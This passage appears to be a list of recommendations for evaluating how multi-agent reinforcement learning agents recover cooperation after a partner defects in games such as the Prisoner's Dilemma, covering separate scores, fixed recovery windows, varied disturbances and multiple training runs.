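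- Separate scores for safety (what the agent earns against a constant defector), response (how much its cooperation falls when the partner defects) and return (how much it cooperates once the partner has stopped). Always defect gets full marks for safety and none for response, while grim trigger gets both and fails on return. A combined score hides these differences and can weight its parts arbitrarily. Koenig and colleagues point out that one such score multiplies several measures with an upper limit of 1 by a speed of recovery that has no limit.
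- The cut-off for recovery and the length of the window, fixed before the test, along with the full curve. Todman and colleagues recommend at least twelve measurements over the period in which they expect a response.
- Disturbances at different times and of different lengths, including both odd and even numbers of rounds in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the spread of results as well as the average.
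- Several independent training runs. Many episodes with one trained network show how reliably that network recovers, but not how reliably the training method produces networks that do. Agapiou and colleagues used three runs per game. If a method's agents recovered in all three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 successful runs out of 30, the limit would be just under 10%.
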